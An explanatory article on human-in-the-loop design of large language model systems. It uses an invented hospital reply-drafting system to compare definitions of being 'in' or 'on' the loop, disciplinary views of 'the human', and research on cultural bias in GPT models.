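# Human-in-the-loop design of large language model systems: who the human is, what they do and what difference it makes

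## How a language model system is built and where people enter it

Human-in-the-loop design means building computer systems so that people take part in what the systems produce. In artificial intelligence, the phrase covers people who label the data a system learns from, people who approve its decisions, and people who watch it run and step in when it goes wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on all three groups, and writers often use the phrase without saying which one they mean.

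A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, then trained further to follow instructions. Almost everyone who uses a model does so through an LLM system, which consists of the model, its prompts (the written instructions it receives), data sources, tools, interface and the people and rules around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

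The same authors divide the work into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and sometimes different organisations carry them out, so a person who contributes early may never learn what happened to their contribution.

### Training on text

Developers and data workers first gather text, much of it from the internet. They clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private material. Developers then pre-train the model by having it predict what follows a given stretch of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands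 of specialised chips.

The people who wrote the text are by far the largest group of contributors here. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call them data subjects and point out that many never consented to this use of their text and do not know about it. Someone who described a drug's side effects on a public forum ten years ago may have helped to train a model that now answers questions about that drug. Data subjects have no say in the result, while developers have a good deal, since they choose the sources and decide what a filter counts as good writing. Ziems and colleagues cite research that found developers' own values reflected in such filters.

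### Post-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Given a patient's question, a base model might well continue with more questions, as a page of forum posts would. It also tends to reproduce the ugly parts of its training text, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives this as the reason for training it further. This further training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model behaves.

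In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For maths and code, a program can often compute the score by checking against a right answer. Tone and helpfulness have no right answer to check against, so their scores are derived from the preferences of annotators, people whom developers or their contractors pay to label, rank or write examples from which a model learns.

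Annotators judge whether one answer is better than another, usually following instructions. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect. They also describe safety workers, who try to get harmful answers from a model before its release and see a lot of disturbing material in the process. Bengio and colleagues call post-training highly labour-intensive, though artificially generated examples are starting to reduce the work.

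### Building an application

Developers then fit the model to a job. They write prompts, connect databases, add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and sometimes give the model tools, meaning other software it can operate. They need domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the field, to tell them what a good output looks like. They may also consult the people the outputs will affect.

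*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. One organisation can be both. Under these definitions, an EU hospital that bought access to a model, built its own tool around it and put the tool into service under the hospital's name would be both provider and deployer of the tool, while the company behind the model would remain the model's provider.

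*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that draft replies to patients' messages at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The clinic bought one ready-made from Epic, which supplies its electronic health record. This system combines prompts written by Epic with selected facts about the patient. The radiation oncology department built the other system, which uses two models. The first finds the parts of the patient's records relevant to the message, searching both the hospital-wide record and a database specific to radiation treatment. The second writes the draft. To choose among models and prompts, the team had two medical residents score sample drafts for correctness, completeness, clarity and empathy.

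Six clinicians later rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had produced each draft. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, and those from two versions of the department's own system averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The comparison can't separate the effects of the models, the prompts and the wider access to records, and the team had picked messages that needed clinical judgement. Still, the department got its drafts by choosing and connecting parts, without training a model.

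### Chatbots and agents

A finished system may work as a chatbot, which gives one answer to each query, or as an agent, an LLM system that takes actions, such as sending messages or editing files, over many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person checking an agent's work has more to review than a chatbot's answer, including the agent's plan, its choice of tools, the information passed to each tool and a stream of intermediate results, which can arrive faster than a person can review them. Many agents pause to ask the user's permission before a step, which makes the user a supervisor too, even if they did not choose that role.

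Users give the system questions, corrections and approvals. Other staff may monitor the running system and report faults. After release, developers collect some of this feedback along with performance figures, then return to earlier stages to adjust the system and often train the model further. For example, a complaint about a bad answer can become training data for the next version.

### A hospital that drafts replies to its patients

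The example here is an invented hospital that uses an LLM to draft replies to patients' messages, which is an ordinary practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. The live trials ran mainly inside Epic's software.

Interest in AI-drafted replies stems from the volume of patient messages. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to research in the medical journal JAMA that Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, link the load to after-hours work and burnout among clinicians. At BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine (WashU), which share a record system, clinicians receive more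 than 5 million messages a year. According to WashU, the software there drafts a reply from the message and relevant parts of the record, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards the draft before anything is sent.

The invented hospital works the same way. A patient who started a blood-pressure drug last week writes that she feels dizzy when she stands up, and asks whether she should stop taking it. The system fetches her medication list and the note from her last visit, and passes them to the model along with her message and the hospital's prompt. A draft reply appears in a nurse's inbox. The nurse can correct it or write a new one before sending it.

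This system is closer to a chatbot than to an agent because the nurse does the sending. If it also booked a blood test or changed the prescription, it would be an agent. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programme in Utah that already allows AI models to refill prescriptions.

### Six people around one reply

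Long before the dizzy patient wrote, an annotator who has never heard of the hospital compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. His judgements, combined with those of many other annotators, slightly influence how the model writes. Computer scientists call people like him humans in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) illustrates how broadly the phrase is used with two examples, an annotator who repeatedly supplies labels at a learning system's request and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

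A doctor at the hospital wrote the test criteria. For instance, a reply about dizziness must explain when to seek urgent help, and no draft may tell a patient to stop a prescribed drug before a clinician has looked at the case. Hospitals can apply such criteria before launch through what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the system drafts replies to real messages but the staff who answer patients never see the drafts. Testing can also continue after launch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) presents a classification of errors, which language models use to check drafts. The doctor may never read the reply to the dizzy patient, but she still counts as a human in the loop under the definition in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), which includes any human input with a practical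 effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance.

Another patient attended the design workshops while the hospital was planning the system, and he asked for a label on every message that software had helped to write. Participants in the focus groups of *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also wanted AI-generated messages to be clearly distinguished from clinicians' own notes, and one asked how an algorithm would allow for people's different diets and habits. Hu and colleagues describe a project that involved patients more directly, with five patient advisers rating drafts as staff revised the prompts. The workshop patient tells the designers what he wants and what it is like to be ill, but they may not act on what he says. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements and design, which places him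 inside it.

Most readers will have pictured the human in the loop as someone like the nurse. He is a reviewer, someone who checks a system's output before it takes effect, and no draft reaches a patient unless he approves it. Poursoltan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" specifically for this arrangement, and one of their examples is drafted replies to patients.

A safety officer reads the logs once a week. If she finds a pattern of bad advice, she can stop the whole system, but the replies in the logs have already gone out. Poursoltan and colleagues call this kind of review "human-on-the-loop" rather than "human-in-the-loop". Others use the terms less strictly. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* proposes an LLM system that interviews patients. Its "human-in-the-loop monitor" is a trained volunteer who follows each conversation as it happens and decides whether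 it may continue. Like the officer, the volunteer can stop the system from replying, but can do so during a conversation rather than days later.

The last person is the dizzy patient. She is an affected person, meaning someone for whom a system's output has consequences, whether or not they use the system. She has the weakest claim of the six to being called a human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues count people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, so by their definition she might enter the loop by replying that the advice made no sense. Poursoltan and colleagues exclude her because "human" in their framework means the health system's staff, although they regard patients as important to design and evaluation.

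Suppose the draft told her to keep taking the drug and left out the warning about fainting, and the nurse sent it. As many as six people would count as a human in the loop by one definition or another. Knowing this doesn't much help her or anyone trying to prevent the next such reply, so it is more useful to ask four narrower questions.

- **Who is involved?** The annotator may have no medical training, and the nurse has never felt this drug's side effects.
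- **At what point?** The doctor could have required the warning months earlier. The officer may notice its absence next week.
- **With what power?** The nurse can block this reply but perhaps not change the prompt that produced it. The workshop patient could only ask.
- **To what effect?** A right to intervene changes nothing unless somebody uses it well. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that when a reviewer barely edits a draft, the draft may have been accurate, or the reviewer may not have looked hard enough.

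## What it means to be in the loop or on the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a literal control loop. In the 1970s, engineers were developing undersea robots for work too deep or too dangerous for divers, and no computer could run such a robot alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to divide the job between a computer and a human operator, especially supervisory control, in which the computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person watches, reprograms it now and then, and takes over when necessary.

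One robot arm of the period could take a nut off a bolt. It gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance, repeating these steps until the nut came off. The sensor sent information to the computer, the computer sent instructions to the arm, and the arm's movement changed the next measurement. The operator had programmed this routine and could interrupt it by pulling on a control stick. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 1978 drawing by Sheridan and his colleagues and labels it a real human-in-the-loop system, because the path from sensors to motors and back runs through a person.

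*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes Sheridan's later definition of supervisory control, in which people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The original human in the loop, then, mostly watched a loop that the computer ran.

### From robot arms to language models

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the phrase "in the loop" to describe people who teach a model. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the aim as training an accurate model at minimum cost by drawing on human knowledge. Typically, developers pick out the examples that the model can't recognise, people label them, and the model trains on the new labels. In interactive machine learning, people continue to teach the system as they use it. Rahwan gives the example of a spam filter,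 where anyone who marks a message as spam is one of many humans in the loop. That person helps improve the filter but can't stop it from misfiling somebody else's mail.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the phrase concerned permission to use force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three kinds. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and fire only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matches the on-the-loop weapon to what US officials call a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels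 of human judgment over the use of force".

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the directive deliberately leaves out the words "human in the loop". He worked in the Pentagon office that revised it. He describes a future missile that a commander authorises and an operator launches, and which then finds its own target with no possibility of recall. Horowitz counts the decisions before launch as human judgement. On Human Rights Watch's list, the same missile would be out of the loop. He suggests abandoning "in", "on" and "out" altogether for such weapons, because the words imply constant supervision that even many existing weapons lack. (He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which US policy does promise a human in the loop.)

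Being in the loop can also mean being kept informed, as when colleagues tell someone news that they don't normally have to act on. Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris, writing in 1995, used "out of the loop" mainly to describe operators who had lost track of what an automated system was doing. A safety officer who can switch a system off but hasn't opened its logs is out of the loop in this sense.

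LLM systems have inherited most of this. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI agent combines roles from three traditions, because the user has to prevent accidents, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, and the user's responses may also become training data. Similarly, the hospital's nurse has to catch mistakes in the draft and give permission to send it, and his corrections may help to train the next version.

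### A gate and a switch

These uses have little in common except that each involves a person and a machine. Baum and Laux propose looking at what happens if the person does nothing, rather than at the person's position.

They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process can't produce an output that takes effect without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override the output, or alter the process itself. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. "Decision" covers any output, including a drafted message.

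A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, because no output goes out without it. Someone who watches and could step in, but chooses not to, has no causal effect on that particular output. Baum and Laux still don't consider her watching pointless, because she would have stopped a bad output. When she does step in, she becomes necessary for the result, and her role for that output looks the same as the gatekeeper's. The two roles differ for all the other outputs, which would have gone out without the watcher.

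An older way of classifying automation treats this distinction as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report introduced a scale of ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer that acts alone and ignores people. Baum and Laux discuss a later version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one of several small increases in the machine's authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because the computer no longer needs the person's approval to act, although the person can still stop it.

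### When a person can correct the system

Four versions of the invented hospital's system show how the definitions work.

| Arrangement | If nobody does anything | What the person can change | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft waits until a nurse approves it | The patient gets no reply | This reply | In the loop |
| A draft goes out after ten minutes unless a nurse stops it | The patient gets the draft | This reply, for ten minutes | On the loop, during the decision |
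| An officer audits each week's replies | The patient gets the draft | Later replies | On the loop, after the decision |
| A doctor fixes beforehand which questions the system may answer | The patient gets the draft if the question is on the list | What the system may do from then on | On the loop, in advance |

The waiting draft and the ten-minute draft could look almost identical on the nurse's screen, but they fail differently if an emergency calls him away. The waiting draft stays unsent, so a patient who feels faint gets no reply. The ten-minute draft is sent when the time runs out, whether or not it is right. Which failure is worse depends on how good the drafts are and how urgent the question is, so requiring the nurse's approval is not always safer.

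Baum and Laux call correction during the decision synchronous and correction after it asynchronous. The distinction depends on whether the person can act before the output takes effect, not on how much time passes. If the hospital held its replies all week and released them on Friday after the officer had looked through them, they would call her role synchronous, with a delay. Their rule about compulsory sign-offs complicates this example. If the replies couldn't leave until she released them, she would be a gate. She would be on the loop only if they left at noon on Friday whether or not she had finished.

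An officer who audits replies after patients have read them can't be a necessary step in sending any of those replies. She can change the prompt, tighten a filter or switch the system off, but these actions help only patients who write later.

Correction in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, is hard to distinguish from ordinary design because every design choice limits what a system can do later. They require that the person be shaping a system already in service, that the rules be aimed at this particular use of it, and that the person be able to inspect the results and revise the rules. A doctor who lets the system answer questions about appointments but not about medicines, and who reconsiders the list every month, meets all three conditions, while an engineer who built the same list into the software years ago, with no way to change it, meets none. Baum and Laux think this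 kind of control may still work for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow, but they have not yet fully developed the idea.

### Judgement formed with or without the machine

We can know that the nurse is a gate without knowing how he makes up his mind, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate question. They call the combination of person and machine complementary if the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. Their example is a judge who weighs a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend alongside her own legal reasoning. The combination is hybrid if the judgement could not have had the same content without the machine, as when a surgeon operates through a display that marks tissue boundaries she couldn't otherwise see.

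A person in either role can exercise either kind of judgement. A clinician who supervises an automatic warning system in intensive care is on the loop, because the system sends alerts without her involvement. After long use, she may have learned to see danger the way the system's models represent it, and that view influences her judgement even when she overrides an alert.

At the hospital, one nurse reads the dizzy patient's message and her record, decides that she needs an appointment today, and only then opens the draft. Another nurse reads the draft first and looks only at the parts of the record that the software selected. He could still open the full record, so by Baum and Laux's test his judgement remains complementary. But if the software left out a second drug that lowers blood pressure, he probably won't think of it. After a year of this, his sense of which dizzy patients are urgent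 may come largely from the drafts. This matters because a human check is most useful when the person can notice what the software missed. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and leave its measurement to later research.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the nurse approves every draft without reading it. The system sends no reply until he clicks the button, so he is in the loop. Yet if the hospital replaced him with a program that clicked the button, patients would receive the same replies.

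Baum and Laux accept this result. Their definitions describe a position, and they reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared and able to intervene to substantially reduce the system's risks. In 2012, Human Rights Watch handled a similar problem differently, by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision over it was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. That makes the label harder to abuse, but someone has to decide how much supervision is enough before anyone can classify the weapon. An inspector could apply Baum and Laux's test just by looking at how the software works, but a person can be "in the loop" in their sense without providing human oversight.

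Rahwan gives two reasons for having a person in the loop: to catch misbehaviour and to have somebody accountable when things go wrong. The inattentive nurse still serves the second purpose, because he can be blamed for the errors he no longer catches.

The other hard case is an agent that needs permission for some of its tools. Suppose the hospital upgrades its system so that it can look up records and book blood tests freely but needs a nurse's approval to change a prescription. Whether the nurse is in the loop depends on the action, so the claim that the system "has a human in the loop" is neither true nor false until someone names one. The nurse is in the loop for prescriptions, and on the loop for blood tests if he can cancel them in time. For record searches, the only control may lie with whoever set the permissions. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that waits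 for the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver can, at most, adjust the braking settings beforehand.

Splitting the work up like this has a weakness, because the steps depend on one another. If the agent fetches another patient's test results, a step that needs no approval, the nurse is then asked to approve a new prescription based on the wrong results.

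What triggers the request for permission also matters. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a separate component that handles human approval for all of an organisation's agents. It involves people only under set conditions, such as a large financial or operational impact, an unfamiliar case, a legal requirement or low model confidence. If the hospital locks the prescription tool, a person must approve every prescription, whatever the model produces, but if the trigger is low confidence, a wrong prescription with a high confidence score goes through without anyone seeing it.

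Cheng and Cheng add that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, this may indicate that the organisation can safely automate those actions. But the nurse who approves everything unread produces the same kind of record, so the organisation could mistake his inattention for evidence that the agent no longer needs him. Other users may do the same, since Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

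### Objections to the loop

Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop". In Sheridan's robots, information flowed in from sensors and instructions flowed back out to the machinery. A decision system takes in information from many places, but its decision does not normally return to them. For instance, the reply to the dizzy patient draws on her medication list and the note from her last visit, and sending it changes neither. Wilson and colleagues recognise one real loop, in which people's feedback helps a machine learn, but note that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

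The argument works well for a system that issues a single score or verdict. It is weaker for agents, which act, take in the result and act again, as the robot arm did with the nut. It doesn't undermine Baum and Laux's definitions, because a gate needs no return path. They also think that the spatial metaphor obscures more than it explains.

The charge of "humanwashing" is harder to answer. Wilson and colleagues use the word, by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that presents a system as favourably as possible and omits its drawbacks. They quote a typical definition of human-in-the-loop AI, which requires only human input "at some level", and find it too vague to mean anything in practice. Developers also have a motive to be vague, since some legal protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters the phrase "human-in-the-loop"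 to ask whether the person is helping the system to learn or taking part in a decision. In the second case, they advise also asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it.

Baum and Laux's definitions rule out the weakest claims of human involvement, such as a company saying that a manager is in the loop merely because he could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. But a hospital could still truthfully advertise a human in the loop if its nurse approved everything without reading it. A stricter definition can't fix this problem; it would take evidence about what the nurse changes.

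In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) think that systems called human-in-the-loop are often AI-in-the-loop. They compare a system that recommends videos with one that assists a doctor. Viewers can correct the recommendations, but the software decides what to show. The doctor, about to prescribe steroids for a diabetic patient's knee, gets a warning from the software and decides whether to change the prescription. Her work would go on without the software, so they call it an AI-in-the-loop system. They would judge it by what it does for the doctor and her patients, not by the software's accuracy alone.

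By that standard, the hospital's AI is in the nurse's loop, since nurses answered patients before the hospital introduced it. Ratings of drafts, like those clinicians gave at the Mayo Clinic, would then be only part of an evaluation, because they don't show what nurses do with the drafts.

The causal definitions don't settle who is in charge. A nurse who writes his own reply with the draft beside him and a nurse who approves drafts unread both count as gates. Authority can also shift from person to machine without any change to the software, if the first nurse gets busier and starts approving drafts unread. Writers also use the terms inconsistently. Cheng and Cheng adopt Natarajan and colleagues' distinction and reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI makes most decisions and people step in selectively. Baum and Laux would say that most of those decisions have nobody in the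 loop.

Rahwan objects instead that one person in the loop is not enough when a system affects a whole society. A pilot who supervises an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. With millions of self-driving cars, people first have to agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Making cars safer for passengers may make them more dangerous for pedestrians, and an operator can't resolve that conflict through careful supervision. Rahwan proposes "society-in-the-loop", which he sums up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. The public would express its expectations, developers would build them into the system, and others would check whether it complied. He admits that this is difficult, partly because ethicists and lawyers can't always state their principles in a form that engineers can use.

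A hospital faces a small version of the problem. If every reply about dizziness urges the patient to go to the emergency department, the hospital will miss few serious cases, but many people will spend a night there unnecessarily. The nurse can check that a reply follows the hospital's policy, but he can't decide for everyone how to weigh missed cases against unnecessary visits.

Baum and Laux's scheme includes such decisions, since whoever sets and revises the rules in advance is on the loop. It doesn't specify who that should be, or how people who disagree should reach a decision. It is also deliberately limited to systems in operation, which leaves out much of the work that shaped them. The patient who asked at a design workshop for a label on every AI-assisted message is neither in the loop nor on it, even if the hospital does what he asked.

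## What different disciplines mean by the human

Suppose the company that trains the hospital's model shows two annotators the same pair of replies to the dizzy patient, and they disagree about which is better. One reply tells her to phone the clinic today. The other explains that dizziness is common in the first weeks and advises her to stand up slowly. An engineer who needs one label for each pair will probably treat the disagreement as noise, or random error that hides the right answer. A researcher who studies patients' experience may ask whether the annotator who chose the first reply was influenced by a past experience, such as fainting on a staircase.

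Both could fairly call their work "human-centred". But they trained in different disciplines and learned to look for different things in a human, so they disagree about what a good result would be.

### Eight disciplines and one hospital

In the engineer's view, the human is a source of labels, and disagreement is mainly a way to judge how far to trust each source. Dawid and Skene (1979) took an early form of this view in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Noting that clinicians often record different answers about the same patient, they assumed that each patient had one true answer, then estimated both the answers and how often each clinician got them wrong. Their example was a group of anaesthetists judging patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. Computer scientists later applied the method to paid annotators.

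Specialists in human factors study how people work with machines, and they see the human as an operator with limited attention. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, operators had to adapt to machines through training before the Second World War, and designers started adapting machines to operators only afterwards. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for rare faults, which people can't do well for more than about half an hour. If the nurse overlooks a missing warning in his sixtieth draft of the day, a human factors specialist will look for the cause in how the hospital organised his work before blaming him.

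Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, developed around the user. Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, described users by their goals and the steps they take to reach them, and predicted how long a skilled user would need for a task. By this standard, a good drafting tool lets the nurse correct a dose in seconds, but the standard leaves out the dizzy patient, who never uses the tool. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, argue that developers of chatbots inherited this narrow focus, treating users as isolated individuals, "farmed for their feedback", and neglecting what a system does to groups and institutions. For example, nurses' ratings of the drafts wouldn't show that patients had begun to expect an answer within the hour.

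In participatory design, the human is a worker or citizen with interests that can conflict with an employer's. Ehn (1988), in *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts*, describes researchers who designed newspaper tools with typographers and their unions. The nurse's goal may be to clear his inbox by five o'clock, but he may also have an interest in keeping the hospital from cutting nursing posts once the inbox takes half the time. A usability test would measure only how well he meets the goal.

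Psychologists usually study a sample to learn about a population, so they worry about whom the sample leaves out. Lawyers start from the natural person, as distinct from a legal person such as the hospital, which can own property and be sued but has no private life. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives natural persons rights over their data, including a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. An EU document from 2019, which Guest (2025) quotes in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, bases the "human-centric" approach to AI on human dignity and the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. This status doesn't depend on how many people share an opinion, so the dizzy patient has her rights even if nobody else in the hospital's records resembles her.

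For moral philosophers, the human is an agent who can be responsible. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve praise or blame for what they do voluntarily. He says force and ignorance can excuse them, but not ignorance they could have taken the trouble to correct. By this standard, ignorance doesn't excuse the nurse who never opened the patient's record. But if the hospital gave him twenty seconds per draft, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

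Scholars in the critical humanities examine "the human" as an idea with a history of exclusions. Wynter (2003), in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, argues that Western thought presented one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", as the whole of humanity. Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, look for a similar substitution in a period tracker, a fitness app and a ring that classifies its wearer's state of well-being, partly by using such products themselves. They find that the products' models favour regular bodies and a sharp line between healthy and ill.

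Zhu and colleagues think the period tracker's problem lies partly in how developers formulate its task, whereas an engineer might say that it needs more data from people with irregular cycles. If the app's job is to predict the date of the next period, irregularity can only appear as a prediction error, however many people with irregular cycles contribute data. The paper's proposed remedy draws on posthuman philosophy, which rejects a sharp separation between people and their instruments. A developer could accept the diagnosis without the philosophy and redesign the app to show how uncertain its predictions are.

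| Discipline | The human is | Success | Failure | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A source of labels | The model predicts the right label in new cases | Labels too inconsistent to learn from | The annotator choosing between two replies |
| Human factors | An operator with limited attention | People notice faults in time to correct them | A job that nobody could do reliably | The nurse on his sixtieth draft |
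| Human-computer interaction | A user with goals | The user finishes the task quickly and correctly | A confusing or slow tool | The nurse correcting a dose |
| Participatory design | A worker or citizen with interests | The people affected share in the decisions | Consultation that changes nothing | The workshop patient, and nurses worried about their posts |
| Psychology | A member of a sample | Findings hold for the population | Findings about a few people pass for findings about everyone | The patients who answer a survey about the drafts |
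| Law | A natural person with rights and duties | People can exercise their rights, and someone answers for breaches | Harm without a remedy | The dizzy patient, whose record the software reads |
| Moral philosophy | An agent who can be responsible | Blame falls on people who had a real choice | Blame falls on someone who had none | The nurse who approves, and the manager who sets his pace |
| Critical humanities | An idea with a history of exclusions | People can see whom a norm leaves out | One group's norm passes for everybody's | A patient whose body or family doesn't fit the usual advice |

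### The same people under five descriptions

In practice researchers mix these views, sometimes within a sentence. *Who is the "Human" in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury, 2019) covers 55 papers, published between 2008 and 2017, on software trained to predict from social media posts whether someone had a mental disorder or a symptom such as suicidal thoughts. Chancellor read every paper closely and marked the words it used for the people whose posts the software analysed.

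She found 164 terms. The team sorted most of the recurring ones into five "discourses", or ways of talking about people: as patients or disorders, as social media users, as scientific subjects, as data, and as persons. "User" appeared in all 55 papers, "person" or "people" in 47, "data" in 31 and "patient" in 17. Every paper combined at least three discourses, and 46 combined four or five.

The choice of word matters because each word implies something different about the people studied. "Patient" implies that a person is in someone's care, but none of the research teams had recruited people through a clinic or formally checked that they were in treatment for a mental disorder. One team used the term "long-term patients" for 200 bloggers on a Japanese health blog site whose blogs carried the tag "depression". A doctor who reads this could reasonably expect the software to work on her own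 patients.

Scientific terms can mislead in the same way. "Participant" suggests consent, but some teams used it, or "subject", for people whose public posts they had simply collected. A "control" should be someone known not to have the condition, but many teams drew controls at random from the rest of the site, and any large random group will include some people with depression.

When researchers treat a person as a data point, they lose sight of her context. Many of the teams inferred a state of mind from a single post, and some counted anyone who belonged to a forum on suicide as suicidal. Researchers can also overlook their duties to the people they study. One team explained that it had not sought ethical review because the data were public and the researchers had not interacted with their subjects. The language of data is appropriate for stating exactly what an algorithm took in, but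 Chancellor and colleagues object to its use in the rest of a paper.

Authors tend to write about people who suffer in the introduction and the discussion, where they describe whom their work will help, but about "samples" and "positives" in the sections between.

Chancellor and colleagues warn that this risks dehumanising a vulnerable group. They don't accuse anyone of intending it, and two of them had written papers in the collection. Their evidence is about wording and doesn't show that the wording harmed anyone. They noticed more attention to ethics and data collection in the few papers with a consistent vocabulary, but that may be because careful authors do both. They ask researchers to define each substitution when they make it and to work with clinicians and the people concerned, rather than follow a list of approved words.

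Hospital staff make the same substitutions. The dizzy woman is a patient to the nurse who reads her message, but to the safety officer who audits the logs, the message is one of several hundred records. If the officer finds that the reply left out the warning about fainting, she corrects the prompt in either case. She has someone phone the woman only if she thinks of her as a patient.

### Western, educated and rich

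Psychologists have reason to distrust the word "human", because for decades they drew conclusions about the species from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) suspected that claims of "human-level" performance by language models repeated the mistake. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions in the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and trust. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

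The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least similar to those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

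Atari and colleagues also tested how the model groups things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Over 20 such sets, the model's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When it was asked how an average person would complete "I am…", its answers were mainly personal traits, whereas people in many societies would mention family and social roles.

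Other comparisons point in the same general direction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which five GPT models all expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The degree varies by model. Of the five models in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most WEIRD and BLOOM the least. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" give answers that fall in the Catholic European part of the usual map of world values.

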